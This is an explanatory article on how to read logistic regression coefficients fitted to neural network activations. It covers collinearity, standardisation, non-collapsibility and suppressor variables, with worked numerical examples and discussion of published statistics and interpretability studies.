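# Regression coefficients and regression predictions as evidence about how a neural network works

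## What does a logistic regression on a network's internals estimate?

Logistic regression is a statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a set of numbers. In interpretability research, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, those numbers are often activations, the values that a network's internal units take for a given input. The researcher runs a few thousand inputs through the network and records the activations in a table with one row per input and one column per unit. Another column holds a label for each input, such as whether the sentence is in the past tense or whether the model refused to answer. The regression is fitted to predict the label from the activations, which gives each unit a coefficient. Ranking the units by the size of their coefficients does not necessarily identify the parts of the network that matter.

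### The model and its coefficients

Each column of the table is a feature, and xⱼ stands for the value of feature j on a given input. If p is the predicted probability that the label is "yes", the logistic model is

log( p / (1 − p) ) = b + Σ βⱼxⱼ

The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds, so the left-hand side is the log-odds. The intercept b is the predicted log-odds when every feature is zero. Each coefficient βⱼ is the change in predicted log-odds when feature j rises by one unit and the other features in the regression stay fixed.

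Fitting means choosing b and the βⱼ to minimise the average log loss over the n inputs, where yᵢ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

L = −(1/n) Σ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

An input whose label is "yes" adds 0.11 to the loss if the regression gave "yes" a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 at 0.1. Many software packages also add a penalty on large coefficients. Without that penalty, the coefficients affect the loss only through the predictions, so two different sets of coefficients that yield the same predictions fit the data equally well. When features are correlated, different sets of coefficients can yield nearly the same predictions.

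Adding βⱼ to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^βⱼ, the odds ratio. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) work through a coefficient of 1.61, which gives an odds ratio of 5, for two people with different predicted risks of a bad outcome. Alice starts at 0.10. Her odds are 0.10/0.90, or 0.111, and multiplying them by 5 gives 0.556, which is a probability of 0.357. Bob starts at 0.25, and the same steps take him to 0.625. The same one-unit increase adds 0.257 to Alice's risk and 0.375 to Bob's, and with a cut-off at 0.5 only Bob becomes "high-risk". Someone who started at 0.90 would gain just 0.078. For small changes, the probability changes by about βⱼp(1 − p) per unit, which is largest in size at p = 0.5 and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1.

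People who build models professionally find this hard. Dervovic and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, the bank JP Morgan. Of the 46 who responded, the analysis covers the 36 who completed the training examples and answered more than 35% of the questions. Each of six scenarios showed the coefficients of two small two-feature models, an input, and both models' outputs. One model was a logistic regression. The other was a linearised copy that replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 1. In the copy, a one-unit rise in a feature always adds the same amount to the probability until the cut-off (0.31 for a coefficient of 1.61). The participants did not know what kind of model either was, or that the two were related. They saw one feature change and had to predict which way each output would move, and then roughly how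 far.

Participants answered questions about the direction of an effect correctly slightly more often with the linearised model, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 16 percentage points for the difference. A small difference is unsurprising, since the sign of a coefficient gives the direction in both models. On questions about size, the linearised model's advantage was 23 to 50 points. With the logistic model, the most common answer was "don't know", followed by wrong answers, and few answers were right. When asked which model was easier to use, most participants chose neither, and only one chose the logistic model.

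The study's design probably exaggerates the difficulty. A reader with a calculator who knows that a model is logistic can follow Alice's arithmetic, whereas these participants had to infer the curve from three training examples. They were also volunteers from one company, and the study compared logistic regression with the researchers' own alternative. But only one feature changed at a time, so correlation between features did not cause the errors. Researchers who report logistic weights would help readers by converting a few of them into changes in probability from a stated starting point.

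### Units decide the ranking

The columns can hold several kinds of feature. A neuron is a single unit in one layer. An activation coordinate is one entry of the vector that a layer outputs. In a language model, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and a researcher can reduce a head's output to a single score, such as how far it favours one answer over another. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each SAE latent gives the amount of one direction and is zero on most inputs.

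These features have no natural unit. Dividing a feature by ten multiplies its coefficient by ten and leaves every prediction of an unpenalised fit unchanged. Similarly, if somebody doubles an SAE latent and halves the matching dictionary direction, the SAE's reconstruction doesn't change, but the latent's coefficient halves. A ranking of features by raw coefficient therefore partly reflects their scales.

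The usual remedy is to standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, sⱼ. The coefficient βⱼ then becomes βⱼsⱼ, the change in log-odds when the feature increases by one standard deviation. Three invented features show how much standardising can change the coefficients.

| Feature | Standard deviation | Coefficient per unit | Coefficient per standard deviation |
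|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Activation coordinate | 10 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| SAE latent (4 on 1% of inputs, otherwise 0) | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The activation coordinate moves from last place to first. The SAE latent drops to last, although when active it adds 6 to the log-odds, multiplying the odds by about 400. Its standardised coefficient is small because the latent is inactive on 99% of inputs. On a dataset where it was active for 10% of inputs, its standard deviation would be 1.2 and its standardised coefficient 1.8, ahead of the neuron, with no change to the network or to the coefficient per unit. Standardised coefficients depend on the dataset as well as the feature, so a ranking from one set of prompts may not hold for another.

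Some authors use "standardised coefficient" to mean the coefficient divided by its standard error. This ratio measures how clearly the data distinguish the coefficient from zero. It grows roughly with the square root of the number of prompts, so with enough prompts it can be very large even for a trivial coefficient.

### A fact about the input, or the network's own output

A probe is a regression or classifier that predicts a label from a network's activations. Here the label is a fact about the input, such as the tense of a sentence or the truth of a statement. A behaviour regression predicts the network's own output or decision instead. The arithmetic is the same for both, and the tables can look alike. Suppose a language model reads 1,000 statements, half of them true, and answers "true" to 450 of the true ones and 150 of the false ones. A probe for truth and a behaviour regression for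 the answer "true" then have the same features and the same labels for 800 statements. The two fits differ only because of the 200 statements that the model got wrong. If it had made no mistakes, the two regressions would be identical, and no analysis of the coefficients could determine whether they concerned truth or the model's answer.

A probe's coefficient is never an effect of the feature on the label. For example, changing a neuron cannot change the tense of a sentence that somebody has already written. In a behaviour regression, the network computes the features before it produces the behaviour, so the features could affect the target.

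At the last layer of a typical language model, the logistic form is exact. The model multiplies its final, normalised activation vector x by a matrix to get one score per word. For two candidate answers, the log of the ratio of their probabilities is (w_yes − w_no)·x, plus at most a constant, where w_yes and w_no are the matrix rows for the two words, so the true coefficients can be read from the network's weights. At earlier layers, many non-linear steps separate the features from the output. The linear formula is then an approximation, and apparent noise in the fit can be computation that the formula leaves out.

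### Three meanings of "important"

A claim that a feature is important for a label can mean any of the following:

- the feature helps prediction: a regression with it predicts new inputs better than a regression without it;
- the feature has an association with the label given the other features in the regression;
- the network uses the feature: changing it inside the network would change the output.

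A coefficient estimates only a feature's association with the target given the other features. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, from the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, contrasts this conditional dependence with the marginal dependence seen in a plot of one feature against the target, where the other features vary as they do in the data. The other features are those the analyst chose to include, so adding fifty neurons changes what every existing coefficient measures.

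In a medical dataset analysed by the statistician Leo Breiman, the variables with the strongest evidence of conditional association with survival were not the most useful for predicting it. The dataset, described in *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001), covered 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables for each patient. A logistic regression on all 19 variables had an error rate of 17.4% on patients left out of the fit, compared with 20.6% for predicting that everybody survives. Variables 7 and 11 ranked highest by coefficient divided by standard error, but a regression on those two alone had an error rate of 22.9%, worse than predicting that everybody survives. Variable 12 alone had an error rate of 15.7%. It was highly correlated with variable 17, which had an error rate of 19.3% alone, and Breiman concluded that each could substitute for the other.

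With so few patients, the gap between 15.7% and 17.4% amounts to fewer than three people, and Breiman chose variable 12 by analyzing the same records, which biases the comparison in its favor. The gap between 22.9% and 15.7% is about eleven patients, which is harder to attribute to chance. A doctor who relied on the two measurements at the top of the coefficient list would have chosen the wrong ones.

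Neither how well a feature tracks the label nor the size of its coefficient establishes whether the network uses it. An activation may track tense perfectly and have the largest coefficient in a probe even though no later layer uses it. A feature with the same value on every input in the dataset cannot improve any regression's predictions, yet the network may fail without it. In such cases, only an intervention on the network can show whether it uses the feature.

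### Fitting to predict and fitting to explain

Statisticians argued over these distinctions long before anyone probed a language model. Breiman divided his field into two cultures, data modelling and algorithmic modelling. Data modellers assume that a particular formula with random noise generated the data, then estimate its parameters and interpret them. Algorithmic modellers treat the mechanism as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts well on new cases. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians were data modellers and thought they trusted their formulas too much, because when someone fits a model and draws conclusions, "the conclusions are about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism". He also noted that many different equations often fit about equally well. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables from 30, and typically many of those sets fit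 within 1% of the best one but imply that different variables matter.

Breiman proposed judging models by predictive accuracy because he thought a more accurate model gives more reliable information about the mechanism. But predictive accuracy does not make a model causal. In a 2020 post on Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, a blog hosted at UCLA, a writer who had first understood Breiman's two cultures as descriptive and causal modelling concluded on re-reading his paper that both are descriptive and only one is interpretable.

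*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) distinguishes explanatory modelling, which tests causal hypotheses, from predictive modelling, which forecasts new observations, and descriptive modelling, which summarises associations compactly. Reporting a probe's accuracy on held-out inputs is predictive. Sorting its coefficients is descriptive, and concluding that "the network relies on these neurons" is explanatory, even though the fit is the same in all three cases. Shmueli observes that social scientists routinely draw causal conclusions from regressions on observational data, and justify this by saying that their theory supplies the causality. An analyst studying several thousand unnamed neurons seldom has such a theory.

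She also shows why accuracy cannot stand in for truth. The expected squared error on a new case is the sum of irreducible noise, squared bias (from a wrong formula) and variance (from estimating the formula on a limited sample). Explanation calls for low bias. Prediction needs only a low total, so a wrong model can win. Take a linear regression in which two centred features really do affect the outcome, and drop the second. For a single omitted feature, the condition that Shmueli gives for the smaller model to predict better reduces to

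σ² > β₂² · n · s₂² · (1 − r²)

where σ² is the noise variance, n the sample size, s₂ the standard deviation of the dropped feature and r its correlation with the one that stays. With 100 cases and both σ and s₂ equal to 1, dropping the feature pays if its true coefficient is below 0.10 when the features are uncorrelated, and below 0.32 when their correlation is 0.95. The exact formula belongs to linear regression, but a probe faces the same trade-off: removing a feature with a genuine relation to the label can raise held-out accuracy.

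This limits Breiman's rule but doesn't overturn it. His hepatitis regression barely beat guessing the same outcome for every patient, which was a good reason to distrust its coefficients, and an analyst who never checked the accuracy would have missed it. High accuracy is not an equally good reason to trust coefficients, especially when the data are noisy, the sample is small or the features are strongly correlated. Shmueli cites a forecasting textbook which holds that correlation among features doesn't impair a model's predictions, but becomes a problem when someone wants the individual coefficients or tries to isolate one variable's contribution.

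## Why can the coefficients change while the predictions stay the same?

When two features rise and fall together, few inputs have one high and the other low, and only those inputs can separate one feature's contribution from the other's. This is why collinearity, a strong linear correlation among the features of a regression, makes individual coefficients imprecise.

### Two neurons with a correlation of 0.99

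Suppose a probe for past tense uses two neurons whose standardised activations, x₁ and x₂, have a correlation of 0.99. One fit gives the coefficients (1, 1) and another gives (2, 0). A reader would conclude from the first fit that the neurons matter equally, and from the second that neuron 2 is irrelevant.

The log-odds from the two fits differ by x₁ − x₂, which has a variance of 2(1 − 0.99) = 0.02 and so a standard deviation of only 0.14. If the activations are normally distributed and the true coefficients are (1, 1), the average log loss is 0.463 for the true coefficients and 0.464 for (2, 0). The two fits predict different labels for roughly 2% of inputs.

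The two sets of coefficients give different predictions for an input where neuron 1 is one standard deviation above its mean and neuron 2 is one below, so that x = (1, −1). The coefficients (1, 1) give log-odds of 0 and a probability of 50%, while (2, 0) give log-odds of 2 and a probability of 88%. A test set from the original source would almost never contain such an input, because the gap between the neurons is 14 times its usual standard deviation. But a different kind of text might break the correlation, and a researcher who sets one neuron by hand and leaves the other alone breaks it deliberately. The predictions then depend heavily on whether the coefficients are (1, 1) or (2, 0), and the original data provide little evidence for choosing between them.

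### Standard errors and variance inflation

Let X be the table of features with an extra column of ones for the intercept. If the logistic formula is correct, the fit has no penalty and the inputs are many and independent, the covariance matrix of the estimated coefficients is approximately

(XᵀWX)⁻¹, with W = diag( pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) )

The diagonal entries of this matrix are the variances of the coefficients, and their square roots are the standard errors. The weight p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an input with a predicted probability of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99, so inputs with predicted probabilities near 0 or 1 add little information about the coefficients. The approximation fails if some combination of features separates the two labels perfectly, which happens easily with thousands of activation coordinates. Scaling up the coefficients of that combination then always reduces the loss, so an unpenalised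 fit has no finite solution.

For a single feature, the formula can be split into two factors:

Var(βⱼ) ≈ 1 / Sⱼ × 1 / (1 − Rⱼ²)

Sⱼ is the weighted sum of squared deviations of feature j from its weighted mean, and it grows with the number of inputs. Rⱼ² is the share of feature j's variance that the other features can predict linearly, again with each input weighted by p(1 − p). The factor 1/(1 − Rⱼ²) is the variance inflation factor. In least squares, where every input has equal weight, a correlation of 0.99 between two features gives 1/(1 − 0.9801), or about 50, which makes the standard error about seven times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated.

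A logistic fit has the same inflation of 50 when all its predictions are near 50%. With true coefficients of (1, 1), the factor falls to about 20, because the weights discount inputs on which both neurons are extreme, and those inputs contribute most to the correlation. The standard errors are still large. For 1,000 inputs with normally distributed activations, the covariance formula gives:

| Quantity | True value | Standard error |
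|---|---|---|
| β₁ | 1 | 0.58 |
| β₂ | 1 | 0.58 |
| β₁ + β₂ | 2 | 0.13 |
| β₁ − β₂ | 0 | 1.15 |

Two researchers who each sample 1,000 inputs from the same source could easily get coefficients of (1.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 1.6), though both would find a sum near 2. Even an estimate of (2, 0) would not differ significantly from the truth at the 5% level, because the difference of 2 between its coefficients is only 1.7 standard errors from the true difference.

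Pairwise correlations can be low even when one feature is almost a linear combination of the others. If a feature is almost exactly the sum of ten independent features with equal variances, its correlation with each of them is only about 0.32, but its R² on all ten together is close to 1. The variance inflation factor is high in this case because it is calculated using all the other features at once. A common rule of thumb treats values above 10 as severe, but it doesn't account for sample size. In the two-neuron example, about 33,000 inputs would reduce the standard error of each coefficient to 0.1 without changing the inflation factor. The standard error is therefore a better guide to whether a coefficient is precise enough to interpret.

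### A coefficient rests on unshared variation

The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, named after three economists, explains where the factor 1 − R² comes from. In a least-squares regression, an analyst can obtain the coefficient of feature 1 in two steps:

1. Regress feature 1 on all the other features and keep the residual, the part that they cannot predict.
2. Regress the target on that residual. The slope is exactly the coefficient of feature 1 in the full regression.

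The best linear prediction of x₁ from x₂ is 0.99x₂, and the residual, x₁ − 0.99x₂, has a variance of 0.0199. The coefficient of neuron 1 therefore depends on 2% of the neuron's variance. The other 98% doesn't affect the coefficient, although it includes most of what makes the neuron useful for predicting tense. A coefficient is usually read as the effect of raising one feature by one unit while the others stay fixed. Here, that would change the residual by seven standard deviations, and few if any inputs in the dataset come close to that.

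The theorem is exact for least squares. A logistic regression is fitted through a series of weighted least-squares fits, and the theorem applies to the last of them, with weights p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. Those weights depend on the full set of features, so computing the residual first and then running a logistic regression on it alone will generally give a different coefficient.

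Removing neuron 2 from the regression would produce a precise coefficient for neuron 1, close to 2. That coefficient would summarize well what the two neurons predict together, but it would not show that neuron 1 is responsible for the outcome.

### The sum is well determined and the difference is not

The correlation matrix of two standardised features with correlation r has two eigenvectors. One points along (1, 1), the direction in which both coefficients rise together, and has eigenvalue 1 + r. The other points along (1, −1), the direction in which one coefficient rises as the other falls, and has eigenvalue 1 − r. At r = 0.99, the eigenvalues are 1.99 and 0.01.

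Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, use these eigenvalues to explain how weights can move while predictions barely change. If the coefficients move a distance cₖ from the least-squares solution along eigenvector k, half the mean squared error rises by

½ Σ λₖcₖ²

where λₖ is the eigenvalue. Suppose the best coefficients are (1, 1). A move to (2, 2) and a move to (2, 0) cover the same distance, √2. The move to (2, 2) raises the loss by 1.99 and the move to (2, 0) raises it by 0.01. Borrowing a term from physics, the paper calls directions with small eigenvalues soft modes. In logistic regression, the weighted matrix XᵀWX/n takes the place of the correlation matrix, and the same account holds for small moves around the solution.

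Small eigenvalues also make the solution sensitive to tiny differences between features. If R₁ and R₂ are the correlations of the two features with a standardised target, the least-squares coefficient of feature 1 is

β₁ = (R₁ − rR₂) / (1 − r²)

and the formula for β₂ swaps R₁ and R₂. When both correlations are 0.50 and r is 0.99, both coefficients are 0.25. Lower R₂ to 0.48 and the coefficients become 1.25 and −0.75. Feature 2 now has a large negative coefficient even though it is positively correlated with the target, and the share of variance that the regression explains has only moved from 25% to 26%.

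### Near-duplicates and exact duplicates

More data can distinguish near-duplicates. If the difference between 0.50 and 0.48 is real, a large enough sample will establish it, and the coefficients will settle near 1.25 and −0.75. As long as the correlation is below 1, standard errors shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of inputs.

If x₁ = x₂ on every input, the coefficient pairs (1, 1), (2, 0) and (50, −48) all give identical predictions, and no amount of data can distinguish between them. XᵀWX has no inverse, so the coefficients the software returns depend on its algorithm or penalty. Exact dependence can also involve many columns. Layer normalisation, a standard step in many language models, subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate. Before any learned rescaling, the coordinates therefore sum to zero on every input, and an analyst who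 uses all of them as predictors can add 5 to every coefficient without changing any prediction. A regression on the scores of twelve attention heads, with their total as an additional predictor, also has infinitely many solutions.

When a regression has more features than inputs, its features are also exactly linearly dependent, at least within the sample. For example, a probe trained on 4,096 activation coordinates from 3,000 prompts has this dependence even if no coordinate duplicates another. Adding prompts can remove this dependence because it comes from a shortage of data, but it can't remove dependence created by the network's own arithmetic.

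### Weights that fluctuate and weights that oscillate

Sharma and colleagues measured instability and sensitivity using least squares on physics data. One dataset has 21,263 superconducting materials and 81 features for predicting the temperature below which each material superconducts. The features include ten summaries, such as the mean and the geometric mean, of each of eight properties of the constituent elements. Another dataset has 40,000 particles from simulations of a liquid close to becoming a glass, and 60 features for predicting how far a particle tends to move. These features are six local properties, each averaged over ten length scales. In both datasets, many features are closely related.

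The researchers first drew 500 bootstrap samples (random resamples of the data) with ten rows per feature, a fairly typical ratio, and fitted a regression to each. The regressions predicted well, but many weights had a standard deviation across the samples at least as large as their average. The weighted mean of atomic radius had one of the largest weights in the superconductor regression and a variance inflation factor of around 10,000, which means the other features could reproduce it almost perfectly.

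With 200 rows per feature, the fluctuations shrank substantially. The regressions explained about 74% of the variance in both the training and test data, so they were not overfitting. But the average weights barely changed, and they still alternated in sign between similar features. For example, the mean and the geometric mean of atomic mass had weights of opposite sign, even though they were strongly correlated with each other and both correlated with the target in the same direction.

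The paper treats this alternation as a failure of physical consistency, but the weights may be reproducible because the data support them. The gap between a mean and a geometric mean grows as the values become more unequal, so a positive weight on one and a negative weight on the other may together measure how much the atomic masses within a compound vary. Large weights of opposite sign can also cancel noise that two features share. Reproducible weights of this kind are precise, but it would be a mistake to read each one as the separate importance of its feature.

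Ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared weights, reduced both problems. It replaces 1/λₖ in the solution with 1/(λₖ + α), where α is the penalty strength, and this shrinks the solution most along directions with small eigenvalues. At α = 0.1, the fluctuations were much smaller and the coefficients' signs mostly matched those of the features' simple correlations with the target. The paper also shows that, for standardised features and intermediate values of α, the inflation factor cannot exceed 1/(4α), so α = 0.025 keeps it at or below 10.

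Stability doesn't make the ridge weights correct, since they depend on a penalty that the analyst chose. In *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics* (2026), an earlier study of a simulated glass described by 276 features, Sharma, Liu and colleagues varied α over several orders of magnitude. The relative sizes of the weights changed erratically while predictive accuracy barely changed, so they could not use accuracy to choose one set of weights over another. The ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue was about 10¹⁸, compared with 199 for the two neurons. Ordinary computer arithmetic carries about 16 digits, so at a ratio of 10¹⁸ it cannot reliably distinguish nearly duplicate features from exact duplicates.

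### An audit of a published ranking

Correlated features also appear in work on language models. Quevedo, Rivas and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation*, trained classifiers to detect hallucinations, meaning fluent text that is false or unsupported. They passed each text through an evaluator, a language model that assigned a probability to every token (a word or part of a word). Four features summarised those probabilities:

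- the lowest probability of any token in the text;
- the average probability of the tokens;
- the largest gap between the evaluator's most likely token and the token in the text;
- the smallest spread between the evaluator's most likely and least likely tokens.

The researchers fitted a logistic regression with scikit-learn's default settings and exponentiated the coefficients to obtain odds ratios. They repeated this with seven evaluators. They concluded that the smallest spread was consistently the most relevant feature for question answering. Its odds ratio reached 957 when GPT-2 was the evaluator.

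These features are related by definition. The average probability can't be below the lowest. The least likely token in a large vocabulary has a probability close to zero, so the smallest spread is nearly equal to the lowest probability that the evaluator gave to its most likely token at any position. That probability can't be below the lowest probability of a token in the text. The paper doesn't report correlations among the features, so we don't know how strongly they are correlated in practice. It also doesn't report standard errors or confidence intervals for the coefficients, so readers can't judge whether the ranking would hold in a new sample of training texts.

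The odds ratios are also easy to misread. All four features lie between 0 and 1, so a one-unit rise covers the whole range. For a rise of 0.1, the odds ratio of 957 becomes about 2. An odds ratio of 0.01 is as strong as one of 100, though it looks much smaller in a table. On the log-odds scale, the smallest spread has the largest coefficient in absolute size for only three of the seven evaluators, and the largest gap has it for three others. For BART, the evaluator with which the logistic regression was most accurate on question answering (94%), the average probability has the largest coefficient, and the smallest spread has an odds ratio of 0.48.

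Quevedo and colleagues also tested each feature alone and found that the lowest and average probabilities were the most useful for question answering. In the regression, however, the lowest probability had an odds ratio between 1.0 and 1.1, or almost no effect, for six of the seven evaluators. Collinearity could explain this disagreement, as could the default penalty, which shrinks the coefficient of any feature that varies little, or the use of a small neural network in the single-feature tests. The researchers suggest giving the neural network's results more weight. A four-by-four correlation table and a few hundred refits on resampled texts would have taken little computation and shown how far to trust the coefficients.

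Johnson and Abshire (2026), in *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, are more careful with a similar regression. They used the settings of AI agents that control microscopes to predict whether an agent would pass a test, with a penalty to stabilise the coefficients of correlated settings. They interpret the signs of the coefficients as conditional associations with the log-odds of passing and explicitly not as causal effects. On new configurations, the regression scored a randomly chosen pass higher than a randomly chosen failure only 54% of the time, so there was little predictive signal to interpret.

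### Logistic coefficients can change without any correlation

In least squares, adding a feature that is uncorrelated with the existing ones leaves their coefficients unchanged, apart from sampling error. Logistic regression lacks this property. Suppose an SAE latent x is either off (0) or on (1), and a second feature z is −1 or +1 with equal probability, independently of x. The true log-odds are −1 + 2x + 2z, so turning the latent on adds 2 to the log-odds at either value of z. The probabilities of a "yes" label are:

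| | z = −1 | z = +1 | Averaged over z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent off | 4.7% | 73.1% | 38.9% |
| Latent on | 26.9% | 95.3% | 61.1% |

A regression that leaves out z can use only the last column. The log-odds there go from −0.45 to 0.45, so the coefficient of x is 0.90 instead of 2, and the odds ratio is 2.5 instead of 7.4. The coefficient changes because the logistic curve is not a straight line, so the log-odds of an averaged probability differ from the average of the log-odds. Statisticians call this the non-collapsibility of the odds ratio. It is not caused by a shortage of data or by correlation between x and z.

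Both coefficients are correct. The coefficient of 2 comes from comparing inputs with the same value of z, and the coefficient of 0.90 comes from comparing inputs whose values of z vary as they do in the data. Both comparisons give the same change in probability, because turning the latent on adds 22 percentage points at each value of z and therefore 22 points on average.

The same latent may therefore have a larger coefficient in one probe than in another just because the first probe's other features are better predictors, even if the latent is uncorrelated with all of them.

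## Why can a feature unrelated to the label get a large coefficient?

More data makes a coefficient more precise, but a precise, large coefficient can still belong to a feature unrelated to the label. A feature usually contains unwanted variation as well as the signal the analyst wants. If a second feature contains the same unwanted variation, the regression can subtract it by giving the second feature a non-zero coefficient.

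### Subtracting a shared distractor

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the problem for brain recordings, where researchers often read a classifier's weights as a map of the regions involved in a task. Their simplest example has two measurement channels. The first records a signal of interest s plus a distractor d, such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the distractor:

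x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Suppose a regression predicts s from two features, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where d is unrelated to s. The difference x₁ − x₂ equals s exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). x₂ gets as large a weight as x₁, although it contains no information about s. In a language model, s might be the tense of a sentence and d its length. Neuron 1 varies with both, and neuron 2 varies only with length. If tense and length are unrelated in the dataset, neuron 2 alone predicts tense no better than guessing, but a probe needs it to correct neuron 1 for length.

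The sign of an unrelated feature's weight depends only on how the distractor enters the other feature. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* describes a hypothetical prediction of a cognitive score from two brain connections. One measures the score minus head motion, and the other measures head motion alone. The best weights are (1, 1), and a reader might wrongly conclude that head motion goes with a higher score.

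According to *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991), P. Horst noticed in 1941 that a variable can be uncorrelated with an outcome and still improve predictions of that outcome, because it is correlated with other predictors. He named these variables suppressors. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example, in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may need age to determine whether a reading is unusual.

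The same paper argues that suppressors make it unclear what "the model uses this feature" means. In the tense example, the probe's score is x₁ − x₂ = s, which is uncorrelated with length because the probe uses neuron 2 to cancel the effect of length on neuron 1. A longer sentence raises both neurons equally and doesn't change the score, but editing neuron 2 alone changes the score by the full weight.

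### A coefficient twice as large for the uninformative feature

In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, two features, x₁ and x₂, are normally distributed within each of two classes. Their means are (1.5, 0) in one class and (−1.5, 0) in the other. In both classes, x₁ has a variance of 1.02, x₂ has a variance of 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. The distribution of x₂ is therefore the same in both classes, so x₂ alone provides no information about the class.

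When the classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the logistic formula is exactly correct, and its true coefficients are

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), an older classification method, uses the same formula. The calculation takes four steps:

1. The difference in means is (3, 0).
2. The determinant of Σ is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063.
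3. The inverse of Σ has rows (0.15, 0.30) and (0.30, 1.02), each divided by 0.063.
4. Multiplying the inverse by (3, 0) gives (0.45, 0.90)/0.063, or about (7.14, 14.29).

The weights are therefore proportional to (1, 2). The factor of 2 comes from the noise. Within a class, the best linear prediction of the noise in x₁ from x₂ has a slope of −0.30/0.15 = −2, so subtracting that prediction from x₁ gives x₁ + 2x₂. The gap between the class means stays at 3, but the variance within each class falls from 1.02 to 0.42. If the classes are equally common, accuracy rises from 93% with x₁ alone to 99% with both features.

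These are the true coefficients, so a fit to a million samples would settle on them, and a significance test would find the coefficient of x₂ clearly different from zero. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the general rule for a two-feature problem of this kind. If the noise in the two features has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the weights have the ratio

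w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

The suppressor's weight is zero only if the noise in the two features is uncorrelated, and that weight can be arbitrarily large relative to the other feature's.

In the example, the coefficient of x₂ is large partly because of the units. The standard deviation of x₂ is 0.39, compared with 1.81 for x₁ over both classes together. The coefficients per standard deviation are 5.5 for x₂ and 12.9 for x₁, which reverses the ranking. With only two features, a pure suppressor can never have the larger standardised coefficient, because its coefficient is the other one multiplied by minus the correlation between the features (here 12.9 × 0.43, or 5.5).

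With several features, one that is unrelated to the label can have the largest coefficient even after standardising. Suppose the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each of three neurons equals the label plus a shared distractor with variance 4 and its own independent noise with variance 1. A fourth neuron equals the distractor alone, so it is unrelated to the label. The true coefficients are (2, 2, 2, −6), because the regression has to subtract the distractor once for each of the three informative neurons. After standardising, the coefficients are 4.9 for each informative neuron and −12 for the fourth.

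Suppressors help prediction. Dropping x₂ from the Gaussian example would produce nearly seven times as many errors. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) nevertheless argues that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical dependency with the target, which excludes suppressors. That definition suits an analyst who wants to know where a network represents tense.

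### Informative features with zero or negative coefficients

Noise cancellation can also hide a feature that does carry the signal. Suppose that x₁ is on average 2 units higher for "yes" inputs than for "no" inputs, and x₂ is 1 unit higher. Both have a standard deviation of 1 within each class, where their correlation is r. The formula for w then gives

β₁ = (2 − r) / (1 − r²) and β₂ = (1 − 2r) / (1 − r²)

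| Correlation within each class | β₁ | β₂ | Accuracy with both features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 84% |
| 0.8 | 3.33 | −1.67 | 87% |

By itself, x₂ classifies 69% of inputs correctly in every row. At a correlation of 0.5, it adds no information to x₁, so its coefficient is zero. At 0.8, x₂ is more useful for measuring the noise in x₁ than for measuring the signal again, so its coefficient is negative, even though a high value of x₂ on its own is evidence for "yes". A researcher who took the coefficient's sign as the direction of the relationship would wrongly conclude that a high x₂ is evidence for "no", and more data would make that conclusion seem more certain.

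### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues separate two vectors that are easy to confuse. A filter is the weight vector w that extracts a signal from the features:

ŝ = wᵀx

A pattern is the vector a that describes how strongly, and with what sign, that signal appears in each feature:

x = aŝ + ε

Here ε is the noise, which is everything in the features that the signal does not account for. A probe's coefficients form a filter that has to amplify the signal and suppress the noise, so they depend on both. Where a network represents something is a question about the pattern.

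The paper proves that a filter determines its pattern. For several signals at once, let the columns of W be the filters and the columns of A the patterns. If ε is uncorrelated with the extracted signals, then

A = Σₓ W Σₛ⁻¹

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the features and Σₛ is the covariance matrix of the extracted signals. For a single signal, the proof takes two lines. Since x = aŝ + ε and ε is uncorrelated with ŝ, the covariance of x with ŝ is a·Var(ŝ). Since ŝ = wᵀx, the same covariance is also Σₓw. Equating the two gives a = Σₓw / Var(ŝ).

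In the Gaussian example, the filter is (1, 2). Σₓ covers both classes together, so the variance of x₁ is 1.02 plus 1.5², or 3.27, and the other entries are the same as within a class. Then

Σₓw = (3.27 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67, 0)

The variance of x₁ + 2x₂ is also 2.67, so the pattern is (1, 0). This correctly places the signal in x₁ alone. The formula likewise turns the filter (1, −1) from the heartbeat example into (1, 0). In the table of informative features above, the pattern is proportional to (2, 1) in all three rows, although the coefficient of x₂ is positive in one row, zero in another and negative in the last.

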